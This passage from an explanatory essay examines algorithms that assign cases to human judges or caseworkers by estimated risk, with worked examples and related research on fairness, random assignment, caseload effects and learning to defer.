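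Valera and colleagues use d = 1 to mean jail earlier in the paper, but release in the COMPAS test. Taken literally, their formula in the test would have judges release the people most likely to reoffend. The biased judges have a higher threshold for Black defendants, which makes them lenient toward those defendants if d = 1 still means jail, but harsh if d = 1 means release and p is the chance of not reoffending.

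In the published reviews of Valera and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked how the assigned judges could sometimes achieve higher utility than the supposedly optimal rule. Valera and colleagues explain in the final version that the approximate algorithm sometimes violated the fairness limits, which increased utility.

The reviewer also objected that the test with biased judges was too easy because, with 30 unbiased judges and 20 cases, the court could give every case to an unbiased judge. Real courts have to use all their judges, so assignment helps much less. Suppose c = 0.5 and a court has eight defendants at 30% and two at 60%. Half of its judges have a threshold of 20% and half 70%. With 30 judges, it can get every decision right, for a utility of 0.2. With ten judges, the five strict ones must each hear a case, so they jail three of the defendants at 30%, and utility falls to −0.4.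 That is still better than random assignment, which averages −0.7.

### Fair pools and fair judges

A fairness criterion such as demographic parity applies to the pool's overall rates, which can look very different from any one judge's behavior. In the example with Ellis, Ford, Grant and Hale, two of the judges are biased, but the pool's decisions match a common threshold. Conversely, a court can have a double standard even if each of its judges treats everyone alike. To satisfy demographic parity in the two-group example, the court needs thresholds of about 38% for group A and 62% for group B. It can produce them by sending members of group A with a 45% risk to a strict judge and members of group B with a 55% risk to a lenient one.

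The overall bias of a pool of decision makers can differ greatly from the bias of its individual members, as police data from Florida show. Highway patrol officers there often record a faster driver's speed as nine miles per hour over the limit, which saves the driver about $75. According to EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), 34% of white drivers' tickets were for exactly that speed, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate in *A Few Bad Apples?* that 42% of the officers discriminate.

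Removing the 5% of officers who discriminate most would hardly change the overall disparity, partly because discrimination is widespread. In a simulation, sending the most lenient officers to the areas with the most minority drivers almost eliminated the disparity. The reassignment worked because the least lenient officers had been working disproportionately in counties with many minority drivers.

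The simulated policy would help many minority drivers, but it would not stop any officer from discriminating. A minority driver could still get a higher fine than a white driver whom the same officer stopped at the same speed. The policy would therefore be a large improvement when judged by the overall burden on each group, but it would not make any officer treat drivers more equally.

### Choosing a judge by race and risk

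The same reviewer of Valera and colleagues' paper presumed that a court would meet the fairness criterion by sending one race to harsh judges and the other to lenient ones, and called this "pretty clearly discriminatory". The researchers replied by proposing that each group face harsh and lenient judges at similar rates. The reviewer answered that one group might still get the harshest judges within each category.

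A court could also easily satisfy equal exposure without changing any decisions, because a judge's strictness affects only defendants near her threshold. It could send the safest members of group A to lenient judges, who would release them as almost any judge would, and save the strict judges for members with risks between 38% and 50%. Both groups might then see strict judges equally often, but members of group A would still go to jail at a lower risk than members of the other group.

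Defenders of equal rates could accept this, since they already accept different thresholds for different groups. But assigning judges by the defendant's race is as much a racial classification as using race-specific thresholds, and it is harder for defendants to notice. If a court wants group thresholds, it would be more honest to state them.

The objection is weaker when the court uses the algorithm only to increase utility. Assignment then brings the pool closer to a common threshold and can cancel out the judges' biases. The reviewer thought this version might be useful in practice.

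### If the court already knows the risk

To choose a judge, the court has to estimate the defendant's risk. It could use that estimate to apply the best rule directly, without a matching algorithm or a diverse pool of judges. It could also show the estimate to the judge, as some courts do.

One reason to assign judges instead is that a person still makes the decision and can respond to facts missing from the file. But such facts can also make the algorithm choose the wrong judge. Suppose c = 0.5 and a defendant's risk is 60% based on the file. The hearing will reveal a risk of either 40% or 80%, with equal probability. The algorithm picks the judge with a 30% threshold, who would jail the defendant either way, which gives an average utility of 0.10. The judge with a 70% threshold would jail the defendant only if the risk were 80%, which gives an average of 0.15.

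Private information would also disrupt the learning process. The judge with the 70% threshold would jail some defendants with a recorded risk of 60% and release others. If she released one at 60% and jailed another at 55%, her threshold would have to be both above 60% and at most 55%, leaving the algorithm with no possible values. This cannot happen in the model of Valera and colleagues, because the judge and the court see the same risk. A practical version would have to allow for inconsistent decisions.

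### Losing random assignment

Random assignment keeps officials from choosing a judge to get the result they want. It also makes judges comparable, which allowed researchers to infer thresholds in Miami and Philadelphia. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) explains that judges in US immigration courts are hard to compare because some may be more likely to get certain kinds of cases, such as those involving minors. In 28.7% of the cases, different judges presided over the first and last proceedings, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Two judges' asylum decisions may therefore differ because their cases do.

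Ending random assignment would also damage the risk estimates the algorithm depends on. If assignment worked perfectly with c = 0.5, no one with an estimated risk above 50% would go free, so the court could never find out that some of them were safer than it thought.

A court could avoid much of this loss by continuing to assign some cases at random. *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can still compare decision makers if assignment is random within each type of case and every decision maker handles some cases of each type. The court would give up some of the gains, because strict judges would sometimes hear low-risk cases.

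### When decision makers react to their caseload

The model treats thresholds as fixed, but a judge who hears only high-risk defendants might start to decide differently. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect in *Too Much of the Same*, with 226 people who classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one kind of galaxy, whether smooth or not, made more mistakes on that kind than people who saw a balanced mix.

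The most likely explanation is that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. A strict judge who has jailed ten defendants in a row might similarly release the eleventh. The study involved galaxies rather than defendants, and the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so the finding is a reason to test whether judges' thresholds are fixed before relying on that assumption.

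Difficult cases can also lead people to quit. Among child protection investigators in Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that an above-median share of high-risk cases increased the risk of quitting by 54%. On average, investigators considered one high-risk case as burdensome as about 3.6 low-risk ones. Respondents to a survey in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) said caseworkers became "overwhelmed" when they repeatedly got the difficult cases. Strict judges could face the same problem, since the algorithm would send them mostly high-risk defendants.

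### Later research on assigning cases

Much of the later work is on learning to defer, in which a model decides some cases and passes the others to people. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train the model and the assignment rule together for a group of experts with different skills and biases. Their method was more accurate and fairer than simpler methods, but the biased experts were again synthetic. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on workloads and also uses synthetic experts, whose tendency to make unfair decisions can vary.

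Fairness is still not a standard part of these methods. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) addresses it in medical imaging, but *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method includes no fairness constraints.

Wu, Kher and Smyth, whose method handles workload limits, also allow for differences in skill. They prove that the best rule gives each task x to the agent a with the highest value of

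μ_a(x) − λ_a,

where μ_a(x) is the agent's expected accuracy on that kind of task and λ_a is a price for using up the agent's limited time. A skilled but busy judge would therefore get only the cases where her skill matters most. To learn μ, however, the method needs to find out whether each decision was right, and bail courts cannot observe this for the people they jail.

Baron and colleagues solve part of this problem with real data on 322,758 child protection investigations in Michigan. Investigators recommend placing a child in foster care (d = 1) if they expect further maltreatment at home (Y = 1). Let P be the share of an investigator's cases that end in placement, FN the share where the child stays home and maltreatment follows, and S the share where maltreatment would occur without placement. The share of cases that end in an unnecessary placement is then

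FP = P + FN − S.

S, the share of children who would be maltreated if left at home, is unknown. But investigators in an office take cases in rotation, so S is about the same for all of them and cancels out when researchers compare two investigators. If one places 2% of children and misses maltreatment in 9% of cases, and another places 3% and misses 8%, they make unnecessary placements at about the same rate. These comparisons are enough to work out which investigators should get more of which cases.

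In a simulation, a system gave investigators more of the cases they handle relatively well and let them turn down trades that would make them worse off. Unnecessary placements fell by 14% and missed maltreatment by 1.5%. If the agency knew each investigator's preferences, it could reduce unnecessary placements by 39%. These gains are only in accuracy, since the system does not try to equalize outcomes between groups of families.

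A field experiment in Peru was less encouraging. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at the country's environmental enforcement agency to get their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases completed on time by five percentage points because, unlike the managers, it did not give complex cases to experienced analysts. A court that assigns cases at random would not lose such matching by switching to an algorithm, but it would still have to show that the algorithm does better than random assignment with real judges.
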